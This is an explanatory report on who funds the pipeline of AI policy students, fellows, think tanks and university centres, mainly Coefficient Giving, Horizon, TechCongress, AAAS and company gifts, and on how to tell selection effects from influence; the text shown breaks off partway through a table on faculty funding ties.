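# Industry funding of AI policy training and research, and whether it changes views

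## The AI policy pipeline and how money could change views

The AI policy talent pipeline is the set of courses, student groups, fellowships, research centres and first jobs through which people become AI policy staff, advisers or experts. They help draft bills, brief legislators and write the reports that officials read, on matters such as safety testing and the export of advanced chips. AI companies, large technology firms and donors who made their fortunes in technology pay for much of the pipeline, and most of them have a stake in how governments treat AI or strong opinions about how they should. It is hard to tell from outside whether their money changes the positions that people in the pipeline later take or mostly goes to people who already held those positions, because in both cases the funded person ends up agreeing with the funder.

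### One career and who pays for it

A hypothetical American undergraduate helps run a campus AI safety group, a club that discusses how advanced AI might cause serious harm. A grant from a nonprofit called Kairos may pay for the club's meals and room bookings. Kairos gives a new group $500 to start with, then funds a budget that the organisers draft with a mentor, and it may pay some graduate organisers a stipend. The money comes from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife finance. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work and said its campus programme had more than 100 organisers a semester, up from 15.

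The next stage of the pipeline is a summer in Washington. GovAI is a research organisation with its main office in London, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* offers $21,000 for three months, along with a desk, weekday lunches and a supervisor. Undergraduates may apply. Fellows pick their own research topic after two weeks of exploring the field. Coefficient Giving is again a main funder, alongside the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

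The student usually has to wait a few years for a post in Congress. One route is a placement fellowship, in which an outside body pays someone to work in a legislature, government agency or think tank. The Horizon Fellowship, one such programme, sends its junior fellows only to think tanks, so the student would typically need three years of work or a doctorate before a placement in Congress. Horizon then pays a $130,000 salary while the host office directs the work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon's first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy and that Good Ventures, another Moskovitz foundation, gave $11.8 million in 2023.

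So the student can go through the whole pipeline without funding from any AI company, while one couple's fortune helps fund every step. Industry could also have funded the last step. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) also places AI specialists in Congress, and Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided substantial support for an earlier cohort of six.

Official records capture only part of this. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) requires offices to report anyone who works for them on outside pay, both on hiring and every quarter. But the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, pointed out in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* that no rule required fellowship programmes to disclose their own funding sources. An office's report can therefore name the programme correctly but omit the donor.

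### Kinds of funder and kinds of support

Stanford HAI's *Fundraising Policy*, from the university's main AI institute, lists government agencies, foundations, individuals and companies as possible sources. This report groups funding a little differently. Company funding means money, computing credits or data from a company or its corporate foundation, a separate legal body that gives away the company's money. Funder-linked philanthropy means giving by foundations or individuals whose wealth comes from technology or AI companies, or who have close ties to them, when no company makes the grant. Open Philanthropy has both links because its money came from Facebook and it committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) noted.

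There is no obvious reason to think philanthropic funding has less influence than company funding. A company mostly wants to protect its profits. A donor may have investments to protect and also firm convictions about what AI policy should be, which can influence grants as much as financial interests can.

Government funders also have interests, since agencies care about their budgets and powers. Some funders can be hard to classify as public or private. POGO described a Senate fellow whose $90,868 in pay came from a national laboratory that the US Department of Energy owns and a private contractor runs. Some recipients refuse money from certain kinds of funders. Encode, an AI policy group, refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at top AI companies, but accepts it from foundations, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports GovAI.

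The form of funding matters as well as its source. A stipend covers a student's summer, while a salary covers a whole livelihood. An organisation may get a restricted grant, tied to a stated project or question, or an unrestricted one to spend as it likes. The *Funders* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists both kinds from Coefficient Giving in 2026: $22.7 million in general support, $600,000 for computing and $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres. A restricted grant steers the work immediately. An unrestricted grant does not, but if it makes up most of the budget, the recipient has reason to think about renewal in everything it publishes.

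Computing credits and data can make recipients more dependent on a company than cash does, because credits can be spent only with the company that issued them and often no one else holds the data. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies control the data outsiders need to study the harms of the companies' products.

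### What a conflict of interest is

Critics often call these arrangements a "conflict of interest". Tim Stretton of POGO, which has itself sponsored congressional fellows, applied the phrase to Horizon in the Washington Examiner, saying that the AI industry was inserting staffers who might write the laws on AI. Horizon answered that host offices direct its fellows' work and that it does not screen applicants for ideology.

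A person has a conflict of interest when a second interest tends to make their judgement less reliable, whether or not it does so in the case at hand. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, apply a similar definition to language-technology researchers with company affiliations, and note that having a conflict does not imply acting on it. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, divides a conflict into a primary interest (such as patients' welfare or honest research), a secondary interest (money, but also career advancement or favours to friends) and circumstances that create a risk of the secondary interest having undue weight. For a Senate fellow, the primary interest would be sound advice to the senator, and the secondary interest would be the salary and the next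 job.

On this definition, Stretton and Horizon were partly addressing different questions. Horizon's reply addressed whether anyone acted on a conflict, but not whether the conflict exists, which depends on the situation alone. In making the charge, Stretton gave no evidence that any fellow's advice changed, and treated a foundation's money as the AI industry's.

In an older case from energy policy, the American Nuclear Society paid $60,000 in 2016 to a fellow on the Senate energy committee who worked on a bill that the society endorsed. Senate rules bar fellows from working on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them, and POGO judged that the arrangement appeared to break those rules. It explicitly did not claim that the society had used the fellow to manipulate legislation. The case also doesn't show whether the money changed the fellow's views, because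 someone who seeks out a nuclear society's fellowship might well have favoured the bill's nuclear provisions whoever paid their salary.

The National Academies cite research suggesting that even small gifts can affect decisions, and that people may not notice the effect. Even a sincere denial from the fellow would therefore be weak evidence that the funding had no influence. The existence of a conflict of interest is also weak evidence, because neither shows whether the money changed the fellow's views.

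### How funded people might come to match a funder

Selection can make funded people agree with their funder without changing anyone's mind, because people who already agreed applied, were chosen or stayed. Fellowships have far more applicants than places. GovAI had 18,000 applications in 2025 and hosted 81 seasonal fellows, and the AAAS chose its six congressional AI fellows for 2025–26 from more than 230 candidates, as Wood (2025) reported. These figures are not evidence that anyone chose fellows for their opinions, but applicants also select themselves. GovAI's criteria include a serious interest in devoting one's career to the transition to advanced AI, which someone who thinks the subject overblown is unlikely to profess. About 60% of GovAI's alumni hold a longer-term AI governance job a year later, and those who leave the field may be the less persuaded ones. Funders can also shift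 a whole research field through selection, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection".

The other routes are forms of influence, meaning that funded people hold or voice views they would not hold or voice without the funding. The most ordinary route is teaching. Fellowships come with seminars, mentors and reading, and a fellow may change position because the arguments were good. That still counts as influence here, whether the new view is better or worse than the old one.

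Funding could also influence people through gratitude, since people often want to return help they have received. Researchers have tested this with gifts in experiments. Dependence on future grants or jobs could influence them too. GovAI's 2025 fellows went on to Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as to government bodies and think tanks. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, a list from another placement programme, includes former employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft's GitHub, some of whom may want to go back. A fellow who hopes for an offer from an AI company has a reason to soften their public criticism of it, even if their views haven't changed. Someone who hopes for a grant from a safety-minded foundation has the same reason to keep quiet about doubts that AI could be catastrophic.

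A funder's choice of research questions can matter even when every answer is honest. Coca-Cola funded extensive research on the link between sedentary life and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues observe that such work can be real and even important while drawing attention away from the sponsor's product. In AI policy, a company might pay for ten careful studies of productivity gains and none of job losses, or a foundation worried about catastrophe might fund research on engineered pandemics but not on discrimination in hiring software. In either case, a congressional aide who read everything available would get a lopsided picture.

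### Splitting the gap

Suppose that people with funding support some policy more often than similar people without it. The difference has two parts:

observed gap = selection + influence

In symbols, G = S + I. Let F be the share of the funded group that supports the policy and U the share of the unfunded group that does. Let F* be the share of the funded group that would have supported the policy without the funding. Then G = F − U, S = F* − U and I = F − F*. S and I always add up to the gap, G, because F* cancels. Nobody can observe F*, which makes it difficult to separate S from I.

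Here is an invented example, with surveys of fellows and of unfunded peers before and after a fellowship:

| Share supporting the policy | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded fellows | 55% | 60% | +5 points |
| Unfunded peers | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Gap | 15 points | 20 points | +5 points |

The second survey alone can't show how much of the 20-point gap is due to the money, because 15 of those points were there at the start and 5 are change. Comparing the changes in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences, gives (60 − 55) − (40 − 40) = 5 points of influence. That estimate is right only if the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which means assuming that F* is 55%. They might not have, since fellows probably follow AI news more closely than their peers do. If fellows would have reached 58% unaided, influence is 2 points and selection is 18.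 If they would have fallen to 50%, influence is 10 points.

The surveys also have to follow the same people. If 55 of 100 fellows are supporters at the start and eight of the other 45 drop out, support rises from 55% to just under 60% (55 of 92) without anyone changing their mind. Small cohorts make this problem worse, because 5 percentage points among 81 fellows is about four people.

It is harder to decide when to take the first survey. If it is taken at the start of the congressional fellowship, any views the student acquired earlier, in the campus group or during the summer in Washington, are counted in the 15 points attributed to selection, even if the same foundation paid for all three. One programme can therefore appear to have little influence even if the pipeline as a whole has a larger effect. The formula can also miss funding's effect on which questions researchers study, since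 funded and unfunded researchers might give identical survey answers but publish on quite different subjects.

No single kind of evidence solves all of these problems. Funding records show who paid whom, but contain no information about views. A mathematical model can show whether a mechanism could shift a field, but not whether it has. Experiments that assign gifts or incentives at random isolate influence cleanly, though usually with small stakes and over a short time. A natural experiment uses a rule change, a queue or another accident to compare similar people who were and were not exposed to something. It can therefore be used to study real careers, provided the accident had nothing to do with people's views. Comparisons of funded and unfunded work measure the total difference between them but seldom separate its causes. Case reports can document how a funder interfered, but not how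 often funders do so.

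## Who pays for student programmes and fellowships

Foundations built on technology fortunes pay for much of the training that leads into AI policy. Technology companies themselves fund fewer programmes, mainly technical fellowships, courses for serving officials and a small number of fellowships in Congress.

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of the foundations. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running list of estimates, puts its giving on AI safety at $400 million in 2025, compared with $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, and projects that Coefficient Giving will give about $1 billion in 2026. The bulletin also projects that the OpenAI Foundation's giving will rise from nothing in 2025 to $250 million in 2026. That foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, so safety-minded philanthropy and AI company money are becoming harder to tell apart. These totals include technical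 research, and only part of the money trains people for policy work.

### Students and research fellows

Some of this money reaches students through the campus groups that Kairos supports. Horizon, best known for its placement fellowship, also recruits early. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that staff gave as many campus talks as they could and had reached a few hundred people in about a year through talks and individual career coaching.

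Horizon now has a separate Career Accelerator, which runs online from September to May. Final-year undergraduates can get help with job applications and, as a backup, a few months of internship funding, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Mid-career professionals can get support for a transition of three to twelve months. Someone without savings may be able to enter the field only with a grant like this.

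Many people then go on to research fellowships. GovAI alumni have gone to the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as well as to OpenAI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, runs a fellowship explicitly as policy training. Fellows get weekly career coaching, comments from IAPS researchers, a stay in Washington and sometimes extra money to support them until a job starts, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Fully Funded AI Policy Fellowship 2025* (2026).

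ERA, a fellowship organisation, is closer to the border between policy and technical work. According to Longterm Wiki's *ERA*, Open Philanthropy recommended £1,876,458 (about $2.3 million) for two ERA research fellowships on risks from advanced AI and a conference on technical AI governance. Technical AI governance is the engineering side of regulation, such as ways to check whether a company follows a rule.

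The fellowships that AI companies run themselves are mostly technical. Anthropic's Fellows Program pays people to do safety research with its staff as mentors, and Google's PhD fellowships support doctoral students in computer science and related subjects. These programmes aren't policy training, but they are indirectly relevant to policy because legislators often need technical witnesses and advisers, and a former company fellow may be among the few people with the right knowledge.

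Companies also pay to train people who already hold office. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, and Microsoft gave multiyear support to launch an AI Center for Government, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *2025 in review*. The centre teaches federal, state and local leaders to understand and use AI. These leaders are potential customers of both companies as well as potential regulators, so the companies could benefit from the training even if it changed nobody's view of regulation.

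### How a placement fellowship works

Applicants for Horizon's 2027 fellowship choose one of three tracks: the executive branch, Congress or a think tank. According to Binghamton University, they answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. From January to March, those selected take a part-time online course on how the federal government works and how to write policy memos. The course ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work on technology policy.

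In April and May the fellows approach possible hosts. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps with interview preparation. Most fellows get several offers and nearly all get at least one. They usually start in the summer and stay for twelve months, or six for junior fellows, with a possible second term. Horizon pays them throughout the placement.

Horizon sets its pay partly to attract people who would be willing to take a government salary later. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that paying much more would attract people who would never accept government pay afterwards. The equivalent salary for 2027 is $130,000, and a new senior grade pays $190,000 or more.

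In the months before a placement, Horizon chooses the fellows, designs their course, picks the guest speakers and introduces the fellows to offices. Its usual defence, that hosts direct the fellows' work, doesn't cover this period. Zwetsloot says Horizon doesn't impart policy positions to the fellows. If the fellowship does change anyone's views, the course and the network of more than 100 fellows and alumni seem more likely causes than the salary.

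Placements in federal agencies usually rely on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets an agency borrow someone from a university, a state or local government or an eligible nonprofit for up to two years, with a possible extension. The agency and the nonprofit sign an agreement that sets out the job and who will pay for it. The nonprofit can pay the whole salary and keep the fellow on its payroll, but the agency supervises the fellow, who must follow federal ethics rules. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described the Act as also covering nonprofits' payments to fellows on Capitol Hill.

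### Horizon, from one grant to a hundred fellows

Zwetsloot had the idea in 2019 while recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that depends heavily on Open Philanthropy for funding. Many candidates knew the technology well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire, and there were few programmes to send them to. Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity that could take donations, so Open Philanthropy incubated the project.

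The programme therefore began under the funder's own name. Open Philanthropy advertised for fellows in "high-priority emerging technologies", especially AI and biotechnology, and made a $2.9 million grant for the first cohort in January 2022 (Open Philanthropy, 2022). According to Open Philanthropy, 15 fellows started work on AI or biosecurity that summer in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The grant comes to about $191,000 a fellow. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that even then the foundation took no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows.

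Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and spent $2.66 million in its first year. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and said that its mission had not changed (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Horizon's other early supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says that it accepts no government or corporate money. Horizon also says that it turns away donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. It still depends on what this report calls funder-linked philanthropy.

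By early 2026, more than 80 Horizon Institute for Public Service fellows had taken full-time placements, and the institute was training and placing 35 more that year, its largest cohort, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. In 2026 it also launched a faster programme for experienced people, which its *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* presented as a response to a shortage of federal staff who understand AI security.

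By the Washington Examiner's count in 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others had gone to the White House, the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and think tanks including the Heritage Foundation and RAND. These placements show that both parties find the fellows useful, but they are weaker evidence that the fellows differ about AI, because AI policy does not divide neatly by party. For example, Jim Banks, a Republican senator who hosted a Horizon fellow, worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters raising concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China.

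More than 90% of Horizon's alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, including some at the State Department and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee told Politico that the committee had hired its fellow permanently. The fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking and research.

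Horizon also makes grants to other fellowship providers. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, which has funded technology staff in federal agencies; $240,000 to TechCongress; and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). TechCongress and AAAS run the best-known alternatives to Horizon's congressional placements, so a staffer who chose either one might still be in a programme that Horizon had helped pay for.

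### TechCongress and the AAAS fellows

As legislative director for Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, Travis Moore had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer Moore's technical questions, so he asked a large technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable" (Bordelon, 2023, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, Politico). That experience led Moore to found TechCongress, which has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016.

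TechCongress's first money came from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. By 2023 Moore said it had cut its ties to technology money and took no corporate donations. The Ford Foundation's *Techcongress Foundation* (2023) records a $615,000 grant for the year to September 2024, and the Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* records $450,000 in 2023 and the same again in 2026, all for general support. Ford's fortune came from cars and Packard's from computer hardware, and neither foundation is mainly concerned with catastrophic AI risk. The $240,000 from Horizon is harder to classify, because Horizon's own early money came mostly from Open Philanthropy.

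TechCongress is also wary of applicants a specialist programme would want. Moore told Bordelon that it was a "red flag" when someone wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. This approach probably screens out some people with fixed views on AI, but it must also exclude some experts. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in House and Senate offices in 2026, working on subjects from data privacy to energy policy. They have some contact with Horizon's fellows, and TechCongress (2026) pictured both groups at a launch event on Capitol Hill that January.

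The AAAS case involved companies much more directly. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, still advised the company's chief executive and was a strategic adviser to OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, he told Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS, that its next class of fellows would not arrive until September 2024, too late to advise Congress on the AI bills then in preparation. Parikh agreed to a special cohort. Mundie wrote to friends, many of whom ran technology companies, to raise the money, and added a small amount of his own.

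By October, six fellows were working in the Senate, with the Banking Committee and in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly. Five had doctorates and two had worked for large technology firms. Microsoft, OpenAI and the three other corporate funders together supplied about 35% of the cohort's money, according to AAAS, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals supplied the rest. The non-corporate share included $150,000 from Horizon, which Zwetsloot said came from "leftover general funds".

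AAAS chose the fellows itself and said that the companies had no say in who was selected or where they were placed. Its normal fellowship programme placed more than 270 scientists and engineers that year, mostly with money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. None of the five companies contributed to that programme. So the companies paid for AI specialists in the Senate while senators were deciding how to regulate AI, but not for AAAS's fellows in other fields. Mundie said that the plan was a purely personal initiative and that none of the companies had suggested or reviewed it. That may well be true, but the companies had an interest in the result whoever proposed it.

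The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had one technology fellow "presented by" Google and another "presented by" Facebook in the offices of two Democratic members of Congress. Both companies said they had no influence over who the fellows were or where they worked. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, told Bordelon that the arrangement was probably legal but almost certainly unethical.

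### The dispute over funded fellows

Politico brought the Horizon fellowship to wide attention in 2023. It reported that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Heinrich, Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that build advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows and the wider network around Open Philanthropy would draw Congress's attention away from present harms such as bias and loss of privacy. She also argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

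Open Philanthropy had close ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. It had made a $30 million grant to OpenAI, one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic in 2021, promised to put any returns back into philanthropy. Levine called it "misguided" to suppose that the funders were after money, and argued that strict rules on the most advanced models would burden rich companies and favour smaller ones.

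The companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". This makes it hard to believe that the fellows were serving a single commercial plan. But Open Philanthropy had a non-commercial reason to want influence, since it had worked for years to make Washington take catastrophic AI risk seriously.

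Horizon has denied screening applicants for their views, but Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said that the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Most applicants with an interest in catastrophic risk probably also believe that the risk is high, though the two are not the same. The passage may indicate how the programme selected people when it began, but it no longer appeared on Horizon's web page by the time Politico looked.

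The offices that hosted fellows mostly said they made their own decisions. Heinrich's spokesperson said the fellow worked under senior aides and the senator decided policy. Young's said the fellow did little AI work. Blumenthal's would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan. A fellow who drafts the options and explains the technology can have a lot of influence even when the senator makes every final decision, especially if no one else in the office can check the explanation.

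Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to funding from both Open Philanthropy and the companies behind the AAAS fellows. He told Bordelon that most people would worry if large banks were paying for staff on the Banking Committee. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. He thought that routing the money through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the link to Open Philanthropy. Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out that other groups also paid for congressional technology fellows.

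Defenders of fellowships usually begin with Congress's limited expertise. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given members technical advice. An aide to Wyden told Bordelon that congressional offices were "woefully underfunded and understaffed" and that the senator wanted money for permanent experts, which would reduce the need for fellows. Moore argued that staff who understand technology are better able to resist industry lobbying. If so, removing outside fellows could leave offices more dependent on companies, as Moore's own experience with the cybersecurity bill suggests. This supports having experts in Congress but doesn't settle who should pay for them.

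In 2025 the Washington Examiner shifted the dispute to export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophic AI risk. In its own profiles, Horizon credited one fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, with work "supporting export controls" and another with research on them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers them. Banks had introduced a bill, the GAIN AI Act, to give American buyers of top chips priority over foreign ones. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped shape the bill.

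None of this shows that a fellow changed a policy. National security conservatives also favour export controls, and studying those controls is expected work for a fellow at the agency that runs them. An unnamed source close to Horizon told the paper that fellows' views on the subject varied widely, and some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. Those essays are better evidence than Horizon's assurances because they are public, but they could come from a handful of people.

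By 2026 critics were scrutinising more than congressional fellows. Crozier reported in the Washington Examiner that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn of AI's possible harms (*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, 2026). The newspaper had also criticised the Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of journalists who cover AI in established newsrooms. According to its article *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, NBC had disclosed that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, partly funds the centre. Tarbell replied that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, and that it judges applicants on their journalism and understanding of AI rather than their ideology.

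*The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, makes the broadest accusation. It describes effective altruist donors and people around Anthropic as one political and philanthropic operation that pushes for regulation. About 86% of its $43 billion total is money that donors have pledged but not yet given, and the total is far larger than any estimate of spending on AI policy training. Calling donors a company's "allies" does little to explain why they give, because allies may share the company's opinions, its financial interests, both or neither.

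These critics disagree about what the funding achieves. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said of the AAAS fellowship that technology firms had long used their wealth to gain an unfair advantage. Some experts feared that the fellows would distract Congress from rules against biased or inaccurate systems. The Bull Moose Project fears too much regulation. Raji expected licensing to help the biggest AI companies. By contrast, the export controls that worry the Washington Examiner would reduce the sales of Nvidia, one of the companies that paid for the AAAS fellows. At least some of these critics must be wrong about which policies funded fellows promote, unless fellows with different funders are promoting opposing policies.

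### What the funding records leave out

Tax filings do not always identify the donor. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists Horizon's two largest 2024 grants as $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program. Both are charities that manage donor-advised funds, accounts in which a donor gives money to the charity and then recommends where it should go. The filing names the charity but not the donor. The public record therefore does not show whether the $10.9 million came from Moskovitz, AI company staff or people with no connection to AI.

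Career figures don't measure what fellows believe. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, the charity evaluator Founders Pledge reports that all the fellows it interviewed thought Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is some evidence that the fellowship changes careers, although people tend to speak well of a programme that has just helped them. The share of alumni who stay in policy is even less informative, because Horizon selects people who want such careers. At TechCongress, about two-thirds of fellows wanted to remain in Congress in 2023 but just under a third could, so a low retention rate may reflect a shortage of jobs more than a lack of interest.

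Any effect in the offices themselves would be hard to trace. Heinrich and Rounds each had a Horizon fellow and an AAAS fellow in the autumn of 2023. If either senator later changed position on licensing, nobody could tell from a list of who paid whom whether the Horizon fellow, the AAAS fellow, a lobbyist or the news had prompted the change.

The most useful missing information is about applicants who nearly became fellows. Horizon and AAAS both choose from a large field and presumably know which finalists they turned down. Those finalists wanted the same careers as the fellows, so comparing the two groups would be fairer than comparing fellows with peers who never applied.

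## Who pays for university centres and think-tank research

Fellows often go on to work at university centres and think tanks. Since at least 2011, companies and technology donors have helped to found some of these centres, which study the ethics and policy of digital technology. More recently, companies have also begun paying established think tanks for research on AI policy, including on the companies' own proposals.

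### Founding gifts to university centres

Google promised the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin €4.5 million for its first three years, after which the institute would look for other sponsors, according to the Associated Press' *Google to open research institute* (2011). When the institute opened, Google (2011) called it "an independent academic body" and promised not to interfere with its research.

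HIIG took much longer than three years to replace Google as its main funder. Google extended its support early, for up to six more years, according to HIIG's *Institute for Internet and Society secures long-term funding* (2013). In *Internet research in Germany supported by 4.5 Million* (2019), HIIG announced another €4.5 million from GFI, a Google subsidiary, and plans for a laboratory on AI and society. Google remained the main funder until 2023. Three foundations have since agreed to give a total of €4 million, the first time foundations have supported the institute in this way, according to HIIG (2025).

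HIIG tried to keep its funders away from its research. An earlier version of its *Financing* page describes a nonprofit company that does the research and two separate bodies that handle the money, but one of those bodies was GFI, the Google subsidiary. Holfelder (2016) signed *Celebrating the fifth anniversary of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society* as both a senior director at Google Germany and a member of the institute's foundation board. So Google had no place in the research company, but its researchers still knew who would decide on the next grant.

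None of this shows that HIIG treated Google leniently. Wolfgang Schulz, one of its research directors, said that the foundations' money brought "the freedom to address new issues", but people often say such things when thanking a donor.

Facebook's gift to the Technical University of Munich (TUM) met more public criticism. At a conference in Munich, Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, confirmed €6.5 million for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (TUM, 2019). Quiñonero Candela (2019), writing for Facebook in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, gave the sum as $7.5 million over five years. He also offered "an industry perspective on academic research proposals", which he said would make them more "actionable".

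The institute's director, Christoph Lütge, said that written terms left it "entirely free" to choose its research and that no Facebook employee would sit on its advisory board, according to Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). Lütge also planned to spend the money on temporary doctoral and postdoctoral researchers instead of permanent professors, so that the institute would be under less pressure to win a second grant. This is a reasonable argument for the institute's independence but a weaker one for the researchers' independence, since each would need another job within a few years and might want one at Facebook.

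Outsiders could not easily check the terms. AIwire's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019) reports that TUM described the money as a donation without conditions at the official opening that October. But records of the Bavarian parliament (Bayerischer Landtag) show that when a member asked for the wording of the contract, the state's science ministry replied that it did not have the exact text.

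Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology warned universities about "ethics washing", in which a company tries to hold off regulation by claiming to act ethically, but said she didn't know enough about the Munich institute to judge it. Lütge accepted that some companies do this, but said Facebook was happy to accept government oversight. He also saw nothing wrong with a company improving its reputation if the research made algorithms fairer or safer. If Facebook wanted a better reputation, the gift could have succeeded without changing any researcher's views, and a survey of those views would not measure that benefit.

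The largest of these founding gifts came from Open Philanthropy, a funder-linked philanthropy. In January 2019, the same month as Facebook's announcement, it recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET, the Georgetown think tank, about seven times what Facebook gave in Munich. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". A further $38.9 million of general support followed, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. Total funding for 2019 to 2025 came to more than $100 million.

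In under three years, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Former staff had gone to the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. Its director, Dewey Murdick, said that the funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without being "wedded to short-term project deliverables", and that experts shaped the research agenda. This is probably the best argument for large unrestricted grants, because a researcher with five years of secure funding can risk publishing something unwelcome.

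Open Philanthropy made the biggest decision about CSET's agenda before CSET hired anyone, when it decided that Washington should have a large new think tank on technology and security rather than, for example, one on AI and workers' rights. CSET's staff could reach their own conclusions on every question and still make security a bigger part of the AI debate than it would otherwise have been.

### How many academics have taken company money

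Grants to individual professors are harder to trace than founding gifts, which funders announce. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to count these grants in the computer science departments of four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley). They searched the websites and CVs of 267 research faculty for awards or grants from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They also looked for a wider set of ties, adding company funding during a doctorate or postdoctoral post and any past work for one of the companies, including internships and consulting. They ran the same counts for faculty who work on AI and for those with at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015.

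Abdalla and Abdalla marked 118 of the 267 professors as "unknown" for direct funding because those professors had published too little about it. The paper's headline percentages leave out the unknown cases. The last column below adds the range possible if none or all of them had a tie.

| Group and kind of tie | Known cases with a tie | Share of known cases | Possible share of whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
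| All 267 faculty, direct funding | 77 of 149 | 52% | 29–73% |
| 135 AI faculty, direct funding | 48 of 83 | 58% | 36–74% |
| 49 AI ethics authors, direct funding | 19 of 33 | 58% | 39–71% |
| All 267 faculty, any tie | 125 of 148 | 84% | 47–91% |
| 135 AI faculty, any tie | 75 of 85 | 88% | 56–93% |
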